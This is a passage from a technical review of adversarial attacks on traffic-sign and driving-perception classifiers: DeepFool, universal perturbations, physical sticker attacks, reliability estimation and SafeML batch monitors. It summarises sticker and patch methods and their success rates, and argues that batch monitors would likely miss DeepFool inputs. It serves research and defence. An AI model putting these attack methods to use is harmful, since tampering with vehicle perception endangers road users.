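The images xᵢ include photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and cropped, brightened and distorted versions. M is a mask that restricts the changes to chosen parts of the sign. Tᵢ moves and turns the perturbation to match the sign in image i, and N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. J is the loss, which is low when the classifier returns y*, the label the attacker wants. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours small perturbations.

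DeepFool is designed to find the smallest change that works on one image. The change in this attack must work on average over many images, so it is much larger. In the best-known version of the attack, the change consists of black and white stickers meant to look like graffiti.

Eykholt and colleagues tested printed versions on two classifiers, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for German signs. For GTSRB-CNN, they substituted American stop signs for the German ones. In the laboratory tests, they photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier returned the intended speed limit.

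| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in the laboratory | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti text | LISA-CNN | 67% | not given |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These results refute the idea that movement alone protects a classifier, but they rest on few images. The 80% in the laboratory is 12 photographs out of 15. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every image by hand to match the images they used to design the attack. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the success rate fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, though LISA-CNN still gave some wrong label 90% of the time and GTSRB-CNN 100%.

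A car first has to detect the sign, and researchers soon began to debate whether attacks could fool detectors. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Lu and colleagues showed that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, withstood the poster attacks. Lu and colleagues later fooled a detector into labelling a stop sign as a vase, among other things, but doing this on the street took large, visible changes to the sign. The evidence therefore supports the sceptics on faint perturbations like DeepFool's, although they were wrong about physical attacks in general.

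### One perturbation for many images

Universal perturbations are the closest link between DeepFool and attacks that could work on a street. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most images in a set, so the attacker doesn't need a new calculation for every frame. Moosavi-Dezfooli and three co-authors introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), with DeepFool as the inner step:

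1. Start with an empty pattern, v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If x + v still has the label of x, use DeepFool to find a small addition r that changes the label of x + v + r.
3. Add r to v. If v now exceeds the perturbation budget, shrink it until it fits.
4. Go through the images repeatedly until v changes the label of the desired share of them.

For example, suppose one image's label changes when its first pixel value rises by 1, and another's changes when its second rises by 2. DeepFool adds (1, 0) for the first image and (0, 2) for the second, so the pattern becomes (1, 2), with a length of 2.24. If the length limit is 2, step 3 shrinks the pattern to (0.89, 1.79), which changes neither label. No pattern of length 2 can change both labels. A universal perturbation is therefore longer than the minimal one for most of its images, and usually leaves some labels unchanged.

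Such a pattern still covers the whole image, so it would suit an attacker who can alter the camera's output once and leave the change in place. A physical counterpart would sit on the camera lens. Pavlitska and colleagues describe one by Zolfi and colleagues, a translucent patch that suppresses the detection of stop signs.

In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a universal sticker position, where the same black or white rectangle would make the classifier LISA-CNN mislabel any sign. They outlined the area common to three Street View images, one each of a stop, a yield and a merge sign. They then tried rectangles at every position in that area, with sizes from 5% to 50% of the sign's width and height in steps of 5%. The search needs only LISA-CNN's output, so it uses neither gradients nor DeepFool.

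They tested six combinations of one or two stickers on each of the three signs and kept the best position for each. The classifier mislabeled the sign in 16 of 18 cases, 15 times as "pedestrian crossing". The best single black sticker changed all three labels, and the classifier's average confidence in the wrong labels was 80%.

That sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign, so it hid about a fifth of the sign's rectangle. Etim and Szefer attribute the greater effect of larger black stickers to how much of the sign they obscure, a very different mechanism from DeepFool's. They added the stickers digitally rather than photographing altered signs, so the study doesn't show that the effect survives changes in distance, angle and light. The study used three images and one small classifier, so it is better evidence of a weakness in LISA-CNN than of a danger on the road.

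### Many frames, one decision

A driving system classifies the same sign in many frames, so whether an attack succeeds depends on how the software combines the results. Eykholt and colleagues expect cars to take a majority vote over several frames. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, presents its tests as the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial systems. It found that these systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, which it calls spatial memorization.

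Memory makes it harder to hide a sign. One correct detection is enough to keep the sign on the display, so the attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect and store it. Memory also makes it easier to get a false sign displayed, since the attack may need to succeed only once. The table gives the probabilities for five frames, assuming the attack succeeds or fails independently in each.

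| Success rate per frame | Majority of frames wrong | All frames wrong (hides a sign from a system with memory) | At least one frame wrong (creates a false sign in a system with memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 84.8% | 97% | 44% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The third row uses the drive-by result for the abstract stickers. A majority vote would make this attack more reliable than in a single frame, while memory would make it fail more often than not. In reality, neighbouring frames look alike, so successes come in runs, and a system may require several matching detections before it stores a sign. The numbers therefore only illustrate how much the success rate per frame can differ from the effect on the system.

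A DeepFool perturbation on a stop sign is meant to both remove the label "stop" and produce another one. If the system has stored "stop" from an earlier frame, the new label has to override it. An attacker using DeepFool can't choose the new label, which tends to be a class the network treats as similar to the original. Confusing two warning signs has very different consequences from confusing "stop" with "speed limit 80".

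The tracker, planner and controls after the detector can weaken an attack further. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three leading object-hiding attacks on four popular detectors, together with the later stages of a driving system, and measured outcomes for the car, such as the collision rate. It identified limitations that kept the earlier attacks from strongly affecting these outcomes, and proposed a new attack, SysAdv, designed around the whole system. An attacker who knows how the system works may therefore succeed even where older attacks are weak.

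### Low precision, safe driving

Zhang and colleagues measured the link between perception and safety in 600 scenes from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. Two networks, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, used a pair of camera images to locate the objects in each scene in three dimensions. A planner then searched for a path to a goal 15 metres away, in the same lane or an adjacent one. The safe driving rate is the share of scenes in which the planner found a path and that path was free of collisions.

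Zhang and colleagues used two attacks. One was PGD, which changed every pixel value by at most 4 levels. The other was a visible round patch with a radius of 38 pixels, which they trained to make the detector report objects that weren't there. For the patch results below, they placed it in the part of the image the car was heading towards. Average precision is a detection score that falls when a detector misses objects, misplaces them or reports false ones.

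| Detector | Attack | Average precision (easy objects) | Safe driving rate, keeping lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN | None | 70.9% | 95.8% |
| DSGN | PGD, 1 step | 22.0% | 96.0% |
| DSGN | PGD, 3 steps | almost 0% | 95.8% |
| DSGN | Patch | 65.0% | 95.8% |
| Stereo R-CNN | None | 56.5% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN | Patch | 47.8% | 54.7% |

PGD severely reduced DSGN's precision but hardly affected its driving, while the patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's precision by less than 9 points and its safe driving by 41 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to where the false objects appeared. PGD produced many, but nearly all were at the roadside, where the planner would not have driven anyway. The patch produced only a few, but some were on the road directly ahead.

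They suspected that PGD's false objects clustered at the roadside because trees and buildings have a more complex texture than asphalt. To check this, they replaced the roadside in example scenes with road texture and fed the scenes to the attacked detectors again. The false objects disappeared. The check is convincing for the scenes they show, but it doesn't measure how often the explanation holds.

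Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that PGD has little influence on driving safety understates the risk during lane changes. Under the strongest PGD setting, the collision rate for moves to the right rose from 1.7% to 5.9% with DSGN and from 3.3% to 11.3% with Stereo R-CNN. With about 500 planned paths in each case, collisions rose from roughly 9 to 30 and from 17 to 56. The safe driving rate reflects only part of this increase because the planner failed in about 15% of these scenes even without an attack.

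Most of the loss in safe driving under the patch attack came from scenes in which the planner found no path at all. It found a path in 96.4% of scenes without the attack and in 57.5% with it. Among the paths it found, the collision rate rose from 1.1% to 4.7%. Zhang and colleagues count a missing path as a serious risk, but a car that stops for a false obstacle is in a different kind of danger from one that hits a real car.

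Their framework plans from the objects in a single pair of images, its detectors use only cameras, and it has no tracker to discard false objects that last only a moment, so it can't show how a complete car would behave. It does show that a fall in a perception score is a poor measure of danger. This applies to DeepFool as well, because the accuracy that remains after an attack doesn't show which errors would have changed the car's path.

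### From a late detection to a missed stop

In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) simulated how an altered stop sign affects a car's braking. They applied patterns inspired by published attacks to the sign's surface in the CARLA driving simulator and chose the pattern that lowered the detection score most. The simulated car drove at 85 km/h and braked with constant force as soon as it detected the sign with enough confidence. It stopped 4.3 metres before the normal sign and 10.3 metres past the altered one.

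The detector did recognise the altered sign, but later. The two stopping points are 14.6 metres apart, which the car covers in about 0.6 seconds at 85 km/h. If the car braked equally hard in both runs, a 0.6-second delay in recognition explains the whole difference. An attack can thus cause a traffic violation without hiding a sign completely or making the detector mislabel it.

At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car's braking distance is about 35 metres from 85 km/h and 12 metres from 50 km/h. If the detector had recognised the altered sign at the same place, a car going 50 km/h would have stopped about 12 metres before the sign.

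Romano Martinez and colleagues prevented the overshoot in two ways. When the software estimated the distance to the sign from its height in the image and braked as hard as the speed required, the car stopped 7 metres before the altered sign. When a side camera triggered full braking instead, the car stopped 3 metres before it. The side camera may be the weaker defence against a better attack, because the same stickers are in its view, and those of Eykholt and colleagues fooled a classifier from angles of up to 60 degrees. Romano Martinez and colleagues did not use an optimised perturbation in their simulation and reported no collisions, so their work shows how a hazard could arise but not how likely one is.

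Later stages can also make an error worse. Liang, Jiao and colleagues found this for lane keeping in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from 2021. They connected openpilot to a driving simulator and placed a patch that looked like dirt on the road. The car moved more than a metre sideways, enough to enter the opposite lane, and returned only after passing the patch.

The planner was part of the cause. Openpilot's network outputs the lane lines, a confidence for each line and a suggested path, and the planner averages the lines and the path, weighted by the confidence. Near the patch, confidence in the lines fell sharply, so the planner relied mostly on the suggested path, which the patch had bent to the left. This rule makes sense when lane markings are worn, but here it gave more weight to a wrong output. When the attacker could alter only 10% of the patch's pixels, the car stayed in its lane.

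### Maps and other sensors

A second sensor helps against some of these errors. Lidar could show that there is nothing where a camera network reports a car. But sign classification is unusually exposed because lidar can't correct a wrong sign label, as Pavlitska and colleagues note, since only the camera can read the sign.

A map can partly fill this gap. If it marks a stop sign at a junction, the planner can prepare to stop whatever label the classifier returns. Etim and Szefer assume a car with neither a map nor a second sensor to check its reading. Even with a map, the car may lack a record of a temporary sign at roadworks, and the map can give the position of a traffic light but not its current colour.

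The software also needs a rule for when the map and the camera disagree. Always following the more cautious of the two protects against a hidden stop sign but leaves the car vulnerable to a false one. Etim and Szefer imagine a car that stops on a motorway because its classifier labels a merge sign as a pedestrian crossing. They did not simulate this, but it could happen under such a rule.

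## What does a DeepFool result say about a classifier's reliability in service?

A DeepFool distance measures how small a change can fool a classifier, not how often the classifier will be wrong on the road, which depends on what the camera sees. A classifier can keep the same label for an image under heavy random noise even when the image's DeepFool distance is short. In one set of experiments, a network had an estimated failure rate about 200 times that of another network despite having a longer average DeepFool distance, though its task was also much harder.

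### Reliability as a probability

Reliability is the probability that a classifier correctly labels an input drawn at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system meets in service. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, work with the opposite quantity, the probability of misclassification per random input:

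λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the profile's probability density at x. Reliability is 1 − λ.

Suppose a sign classifier mislabels 0.2% of signs in clear daylight, 2% in rain and 20% in rain at night. If these conditions make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the profile, the overall error rate λ is 0.18% + 0.16% + 0.40% = 0.74%. In a wet winter with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, λ rises to 2.72%. The classifier and its DeepFool distances on a fixed test set are the same in both cases.

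Worst-case robustness depends on whether any perturbation within a budget changes the label, however unlikely that perturbation is in service, so it doesn't involve the profile. It also doesn't depend on whether the original label was correct. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels everything "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless. DeepFool would never find a perturbation that changes its label.

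A more accurate network can have a shorter average DeepFool distance than a less accurate one. In the 2015 tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, this was true of the two CIFAR-10 networks. It was also true on ImageNet, where GoogLeNet had a lower error rate than CaffeNet (31.3% against 42.6%) but a shorter distance. On MNIST, the more accurate network had the longer distance.

The direct way to estimate λ is to test the classifier on images drawn from the profile, but establishing a low failure rate takes many images. If a classifier makes no errors on N independent images, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that λ is below about 3/N. A perfect score on the 12,630 GTSRB test images would give an upper limit of 0.024%, and that limit would apply only to a car that encounters signs in the same proportions and conditions as the benchmark.

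### Rare attacks and the average

Attacks enter the profile through their frequency. Let a be the share of inputs that an attacker alters, e the error rate on ordinary inputs and q the attack's success rate. With 1% ordinary error, 95% attack success and one attacked input in a thousand, the total error is

(1 − a)e + aq = 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.01094

or about 1.09%. Stopping every attack would lower this to 1.00%. Reducing the ordinary error rate from 1% to 0.9% would lower it slightly more.

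The formula also gives the effect of adversarial training on total error. Suppose training cut attack success from 95% to 30% but raised ordinary error from 1% to 1.5%. Total error would rise to 1.53%. Training would lower total error only if attackers altered more than about one input in 130.

But the average error rate is misleading if an attacker chooses when to attack, because it counts every error equally. Suppose that one in 1,000 ordinary errors happens when a wrong label is dangerous, but half of successful attacks do. In a million inputs, the classifier makes 9,990 ordinary errors, about 10 of them dangerous, and 950 errors under attack, 475 of them dangerous. Attacks then cause 9% of all errors and 98% of the dangerous ones.

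The frequency of attacks is also hard to predict from past data. Attackers are likely to repeat an attack that works, and it may work on every car with the same network, whereas fog doesn't become more common because a classifier handles it badly. The definition of λ also assumes that successive inputs are independent, but an attacker can alter every frame of the same stop sign. For deliberate attacks, the success rate within a stated perturbation budget is therefore more informative than a total averaged over all driving.

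### Why noise rarely finds the short way

A short DeepFool distance would be alarming even without attackers if ordinary camera noise often crossed the same boundary. For a flat boundary, the chance is easy to calculate. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation s, to every pixel value. Only the component at right angles to the boundary brings the image closer to it. That component also has standard deviation s, however many pixel values there are, so the label of an image at distance d flips with probability

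Φ(−d/s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, the adversarial perturbation has length d = 0.5, and random noise has standard deviation s = 0.1 in each value. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5, about eleven times that of the adversarial perturbation. It changes a typical pixel value by about 26 levels out of 255, which is visible as grain, but it flips the label only about three times in ten million. Even if all 42 rival classes had flat boundaries at this distance, the probability would be at most 42 times as high, or about one in 80,000.

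The result is very sensitive to d, and for a real network DeepFool gives only an upper bound on d. If d were actually a third of 0.5, the formula would give about 5%.

Images close to the boundary therefore cause most of the failures under noise, but they hardly affect the average distance. Suppose one classifier has a distance of 0.3 for every sign, and another has 0.5 for 99% of signs and 0.1 for the rest. With s = 0.1, the first fails on 0.13% of noisy signs and the second on 0.16%, even though the second's average distance is longer. A spread this wide is realistic. In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, DeepFool's perturbations for AlexNet averaged about a thousandth of the image's length, but the shortest were about a hundred-millionth.

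### The effect of curvature

A curved boundary can change these probabilities greatly. For example, if the boundary were a sphere of radius 0.5 around the image, noise of length 5.5 would always cross it.

Much gentler curvature can still change the failure rate. Suppose the image is inside a sphere of radius 31, at a distance of 0.5 from the surface. The noise moves it almost entirely sideways, parallel to the nearest part of the surface. After a sideways move of 5.5, the surface has curved inwards by about 0.5, so the image ends up outside roughly half the time. Over the length of the DeepFool perturbation, the surface departs from a flat one by only 0.004. DeepFool would therefore return nearly the same distance as for a flat surface, but the failure rate under noise would be about 50% instead of three in ten million.

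Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove when a flat decision boundary is a good approximation. They compare the minimal perturbation with the shortest one in a random subspace of m dimensions, where the attacker can combine only m randomly chosen patterns. For a linear classifier with n pixel values, the restricted perturbation is about √(n/m) times as long as the minimal one. With a single random direction (m = 1), the factor is about √n, or 55 for 3,072 pixel values.

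The theorem gives loose bounds for a single random direction, because that direction may be almost parallel to the boundary. With two classes and a probability of at least 90%, the bounds on the factor are about 17 and 1,830.

For curved boundaries, the theorem also limits curvature, and the limit shrinks in proportion to m/n. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it, and use the smallest such ball over the whole boundary between two classes. For a single random direction (m = 1) and 3,072 pixel values (n = 3,072), a guarantee with 80% probability requires a ball radius about 17 million times the distance to the boundary. The sphere of radius 31 falls far short of this requirement, since its radius is only 62 times the distance.

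Such a condition is hard to check on a real network. Fawzi and colleagues found the curvature too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where several classes met. They also tested the √(n/m) rule on four networks, with 1,000 images each and a search similar to DeepFool. When m was a hundredth of n, the average perturbation was between 4% and 10% longer than the rule predicted. These tests support the rule well for subspaces of that size, but they are weaker evidence for a single random direction, where the perturbation has to be much longer and curvature can have a larger effect.

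*An Estimator for the Sensitivity* reports that random perturbations of DeepFool's size have little effect, but noise eleven times as large could behave differently.

Disturbances on the road are also less random than Gaussian noise. A shadow or a smear on the lens changes many neighbouring pixels together, so it can have a larger component towards the boundary. The subspace result gives an idea of the risk, since an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum. Fawzi and colleagues changed an image's label to "pineapple", without visibly changing the image, by adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". But an attacker searches for the worst combination of patterns, which weather would produce only by chance, so these results don't give a failure rate for rain. A developer would have to measure that rate on images taken in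 rain.

### Weighting robustness by the operational profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine local robustness with the operational profile to estimate λ. They divide the input space into small cells and use the sum

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels a random point there. The method has four steps:

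1. Choose the cell size. The method assumes that images of different true classes are at least 2r apart, and estimates r from the data. A cell smaller than r should then contain only one true class.
2. Estimate the profile with kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps.
3. Draw random points in each cell and record the share that the classifier mislabels. Labelled data in the cell supply the true label. In an empty cell, the majority of the classifier's own predictions serves as the true label. A cell with data from two classes counts as wrong throughout.
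4. Add up the weighted results and calculate an upper confidence limit from their variance.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with points that could represent red and green traffic lights, in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average λᵢ was 0.30% with equal weights and 0.49% with the profile's weights. The second average was higher because inputs were most common near the decision boundary, where the classifier made most of its errors. Equal weights would therefore have overstated the classifier's reliability under the profile.

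However, the test error was 1.80%, which estimates the same λ if the test points came from the same profile. The rule for empty cells probably explains part of the gap. It takes an empty cell's "true" label from the classifier's own predictions, so if the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the cell counts as perfect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption when a classifier performs very poorly in some regions.

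The published table gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper confidence limit of 0.4899%, but the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.88% for that variance. The published limit is correct only if the variance column actually contains standard deviations.

The method also assumes that inputs within a cell are uniformly distributed, so a DeepFool example counts only in proportion to the tiny volume of inputs like it. That is reasonable for noise, but an attacker deliberately picks such inputs. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that testers search for adversarial examples that are relatively likely to occur in service, since finding the others may do little for reliability. This advice suits accidental failures better than those caused by an attacker.

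### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Splitting the range of each of 3,072 values in half gives 2^3,072 cells, a number with 925 digits. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, to reduce MNIST to 8 dimensions and CIFAR-10 to 16. They then assessed only the most probable cells.

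A cautious assessor could count all the unassessed cells as failures. If the assessed cells covered 99% of the profile with an error rate of 0.1%, the estimate of λ would be 1.1%, of which 1 percentage point would come from the unassessed cells.

Dong and colleagues later replaced the ranking with random sampling. They reconstructed images from the compressed data, drew a ball of fixed L-infinity radius around each and estimated the share of points in the ball that the classifier mislabels. Plain sampling would need about a billion points to find an event with a probability of one in a billion, so they sampled in stages. Each stage keeps the samples closest to failure, typically the top tenth, and starts the next stage from them. If each stage keeps a tenth, nine stages are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

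They also ran DeepFool on the same networks.

| Network | Test error | Average DeepFool distance | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 2.35% | 0.198 | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.514 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8.54% | 0.032 | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 0.337 | 9.7% |

Within each data set, the network with the longer DeepFool distance had the lower λ. This pattern did not hold across data sets. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a longer average distance than the standard MNIST network, but its estimated λ was about 200 times as high. A DeepFool distance therefore can't be converted into a failure rate without more information about the task.

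The values of λ are uncertain. The first version of the method gave 3.65% for a standard MNIST network, 77 times the later estimate, although the training and test errors were the same. The later estimate is also only a fiftieth of the test error, possibly because the reconstructed images tend to lose the unusual details that cause errors.

The weighting may be another reason. The later version samples images from the data and then weights each by its probability density. If the data already follow the profile, as the method assumes, common images count twice, because they appear more often and also get more weight. Suppose 90 of 100 images show a common kind of sign, 10 show a rare kind, and both kinds occupy equal volumes of the input space. The common images have nine times the density, so the rare kind's share of the total weight falls from 10% to 10/820, or 1.2%. A classifier that failed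 on every rare sign and no common ones would have an estimated λ of 1.2% instead of 10%.

### Traffic signs on a small robot

Dong and colleagues also applied their method to a small wheeled robot that detects stop, park, cycle, cross and one-way signs. They trained the same detector with and without adversarial examples. Adversarial training lowered the mean average precision on test images from 98.8% to 80.1%, and the figure for one-way signs from 99.0% to 52.0%.

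It reduced λ on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simulated underwater vehicle, but based on the vehicle's results, Dong and colleagues warned that it can harm reliability when it lowers accuracy too much. A greater distance to the decision boundary helps little if the detector already misses or mislabels the unaltered sign.

The only direct check of λ against plain sampling used a medical model with 11 inputs, and the method agreed with an estimate from 100,000 random samples. No comparable check exists for images, and the robot's signs differ greatly from conditions on a public road.

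Dong and colleagues use λ as one input to a safety analysis of the whole system. For the underwater vehicle, they used a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of component failures, to trace how a misclassification could lead to an unsafe distance from equipment. They also note that only some misclassifications affect safety. Labelling a red traffic light as green is dangerous, while the reverse mainly causes delay. A safety estimate would therefore count the two errors separately, whereas DeepFool stops at the nearest wrong label.

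Any estimate of λ becomes outdated when the profile changes, for instance when a car moves to another country or winter begins. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile from the images that arrive in service, which needs no labels. Statistical distance from the training data may also give a warning. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work reporting that this distance tends to rise as accuracy falls.

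## Can monitors that compare batches of inputs with training data notice DeepFool inputs?

Monitors that compare batches of inputs with training data would probably miss most DeepFool inputs. DeepFool's changes to pixel values are usually too small to stand out from the ordinary variation between batches. A monitor that compares features from inside the classifier could notice a batch that consists mostly of DeepFool inputs, but not a few such inputs among many harmless ones. No published test of such a monitor on DeepFool inputs appears to exist, so these conclusions rest mainly on calculation.

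### How SafeML works

Researchers have tested SafeML, a batch monitor, on traffic signs. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues proposed it in *SafeML* (2020) as a check that works with any classifier, because it needs only the data and the classifier's labels. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), a paper on a quantum computing version, SafeML is one of the few techniques that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites for measuring uncertainty in machine learning.

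The method has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on trusted, labelled images and check that it is accurate enough.
2. For every class and every feature, store the distribution of the feature's values in the training images. A feature can be a single pixel value or an output of one of the network's layers.
3. In service, collect incoming images in a buffer and group them by the label that the classifier gives them, since nobody knows their true labels.
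4. For each class and feature, compute the statistical distance between the buffered values and the stored ones.
5. Compare the distance with a threshold. If the distance is below it, trust the classifier. If it is slightly above, collect more images. If it is far above, hand over to a human.

In a car, the human would be the driver or, if the car has no steering wheel, a remote operator. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, who adapted SafeML to images, acknowledge in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* that a handover may take too long in some situations. SafeML's documentation leaves the buffer size and the threshold to experts on each application, because no single value is safe for all applications.

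### Distances between two distributions

The distances in step 4 compare empirical distribution functions. For a set of values, F(z) is the share of them that are no larger than z, so it rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which *MAGDiff* (2023) also uses to detect changes in data, is the largest vertical gap between the two functions:

D = max over z of |F_train(z) − F_buffer(z)|

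The Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

W = ∫ |F_train(z) − F_buffer(z)| dz

Suppose that one pixel has the values 100, 110, 120 and 130 in four training images, and 102, 112, 122 and 132 in four buffered images. The two functions differ by at most one image in four, so D is 0.25. The area between them, W, is 2 because each value moved by 2 levels. If the buffered values were 109, 119, 129 and 139, W would rise to 9, but D would still be 0.25.

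SafeML's other distances use the same gaps in different ways:

- The Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other.
- The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps.
- The Anderson-Darling distance does the same but gives more weight to gaps among very low and very high values.
- A combined Wasserstein-Anderson-Darling distance applies a similar weighting to the area between the functions.

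A later version adds the Epps-Singleton test, which compares Fourier transforms of the two distributions.

Each of these distances applies to one feature at a time. An image with thousands of pixel values therefore yields thousands of distances, which the monitor must combine, for instance by averaging them.

### Does a larger distance mean lower accuracy?

SafeML is useful only if accuracy falls as the distance between training data and new data rises. The derivation in the 2020 paper doesn't establish this. It covers two classes and a single feature, and the error is 1 minus the gap between the two classes' distribution functions at the classifier's threshold. A wider gap between classes therefore means fewer errors, whereas SafeML relies on a wider gap between training data and new data meaning more errors. The link between distance and accuracy is thus an empirical claim that depends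 on the kinds of change in the experiments.

The 2020 experiments used three artificial data sets (XOR, Spiral and Circle), each with two features and two classes, and no images. On XOR, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimated accuracy of 93.1% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose lowest accuracy over ten test rounds was 97.5%. The estimates were furthest off for the least reliable classifier, a linear one. Its lowest accuracy was 50.8%, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was 77.2% and the estimate from the combined Wasserstein-Anderson-Darling distance was 98.6%.

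Aslansefat and colleagues also used simulated network traffic containing denial-of-service and web attacks. Those attacks target computers on the network, and the classifier's task is to recognise them. They are not perturbations optimised to fool the classifier, so the results provide little evidence about DeepFool.

The image version, SafeML II, uses GTSRB. Aslansefat and colleagues scaled the signs to 30 × 30 pixels and compared the distributions of the 2,700 pixel values. Their network was 97.97% accurate on the test set. For the 60 km/h speed limit, it mislabelled 15 of 450 test images, and they set the buffer size to 15. The mislabelled images differed from the training data mainly in the middle, where the sign's digits are.

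They then used the distances to estimate the accuracy for five safety-critical classes. The Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for three of them. For the other two, the Anderson-Darling distance and a confidence limit based on past accuracy did better. The experiment used only ordinary test images, so it tested natural variation and not attacks, although the paper mentions cyber-attacks as a possible cause of unclear images.

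SafeML II also discards distances that could easily be due to chance. It estimates a p-value for each distance, the probability of a distance at least as large if the two sets came from the same distribution, and keeps only distances with a p-value below 0.05. With 2,700 pixel values, about 135 would pass this test even if nothing had changed. One passage in the paper describes accepting the classifier's label when the distance is above the threshold. This must be a slip, since the rest of the method treats a large distance as a warning.

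The evidence from road scenes is harder to interpret. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist cropped vehicles, pedestrians and other objects from nuImages, a set of 93,000 annotated driving images. They trained a network on 23 classes and compared each class's training images with its test images. They conclude that accuracy is correlated with the distance between the two sets, but they give no correlation coefficient.

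Bergler and colleagues describe the correlation between distance and accuracy inconsistently. They write that the distance is greater for each class "even if the accuracy of the classification is better", which suggests that distance and accuracy rise together. But the class for movable barriers had a high distance and the lowest accuracy, 76% against an average of 91%. They attribute both to the many types of barrier in that class.

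The study also did not introduce a shift. The test and validation images came from a random split, so differences between classes may reflect how varied each class is and how many images it has. A small class tends to have a larger distance by chance alone. The study therefore shows that one can compute the distances for road objects, but not that they reveal when a classifier has become unreliable.

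DeepFool is a particularly bad case for any correlation between a batch's distance from the training data and the classifier's accuracy, because it can reduce accuracy on the batch to zero while hardly changing the pixel values.

### Buffer size and threshold

*Keep your Distance*, a 2022 study by Farhad and colleagues, proposed a way to choose the buffer size and the threshold. They first used the driving simulator CARLA, with a classifier that distinguished safe, moderate and dangerous driving from driving data rather than images. A power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size, gave a maximum of 91 samples. They multiplied this by 1.3 and rounded up to 120, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second.

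To set the threshold, the researchers started from the average distance between misclassified inputs and the training data, then raised it in small steps. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.019 for correctly classified inputs and 0.083 for misclassified ones, yet this was the only distance for which they found no suitable factor for raising the threshold. For dangerous driving, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse with all the distances.

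The test compared "good" batches, in which 96 of 120 inputs were classified correctly, with "bad" batches, in which none were. A batch with 115 correctly classified inputs and five DeepFool inputs would have more correct classifications than a good batch, so by this standard the monitor should not raise an alarm.

A second experiment used a GTSRB network with an accuracy of 99.73%. The network made too few errors to test the monitor, so one class was then left out of the training data, which lowered the accuracy to 97.5%. With large enough batches, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. But most of the misclassified images showed a kind of sign that was missing from the training data, which is a far larger change than a DeepFool perturbation. The distances were also computed on features from the network's last layer, not on pixels.

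A later version replaces the fixed threshold with an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) added artificial fog and frost to GTSRB images and built batches with different shares of misclassified images. They then fitted a curve that gives the expected error rate for each distance. Any distance below the smallest in the calibration data gets an uncertainty of 0.

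They tested the score on batches of 50 images with the same corruptions and with others. The monitor rejected batches with an uncertainty above 0.5. In the table, a missed batch is one that the monitor accepted even though its accuracy was below 50%.

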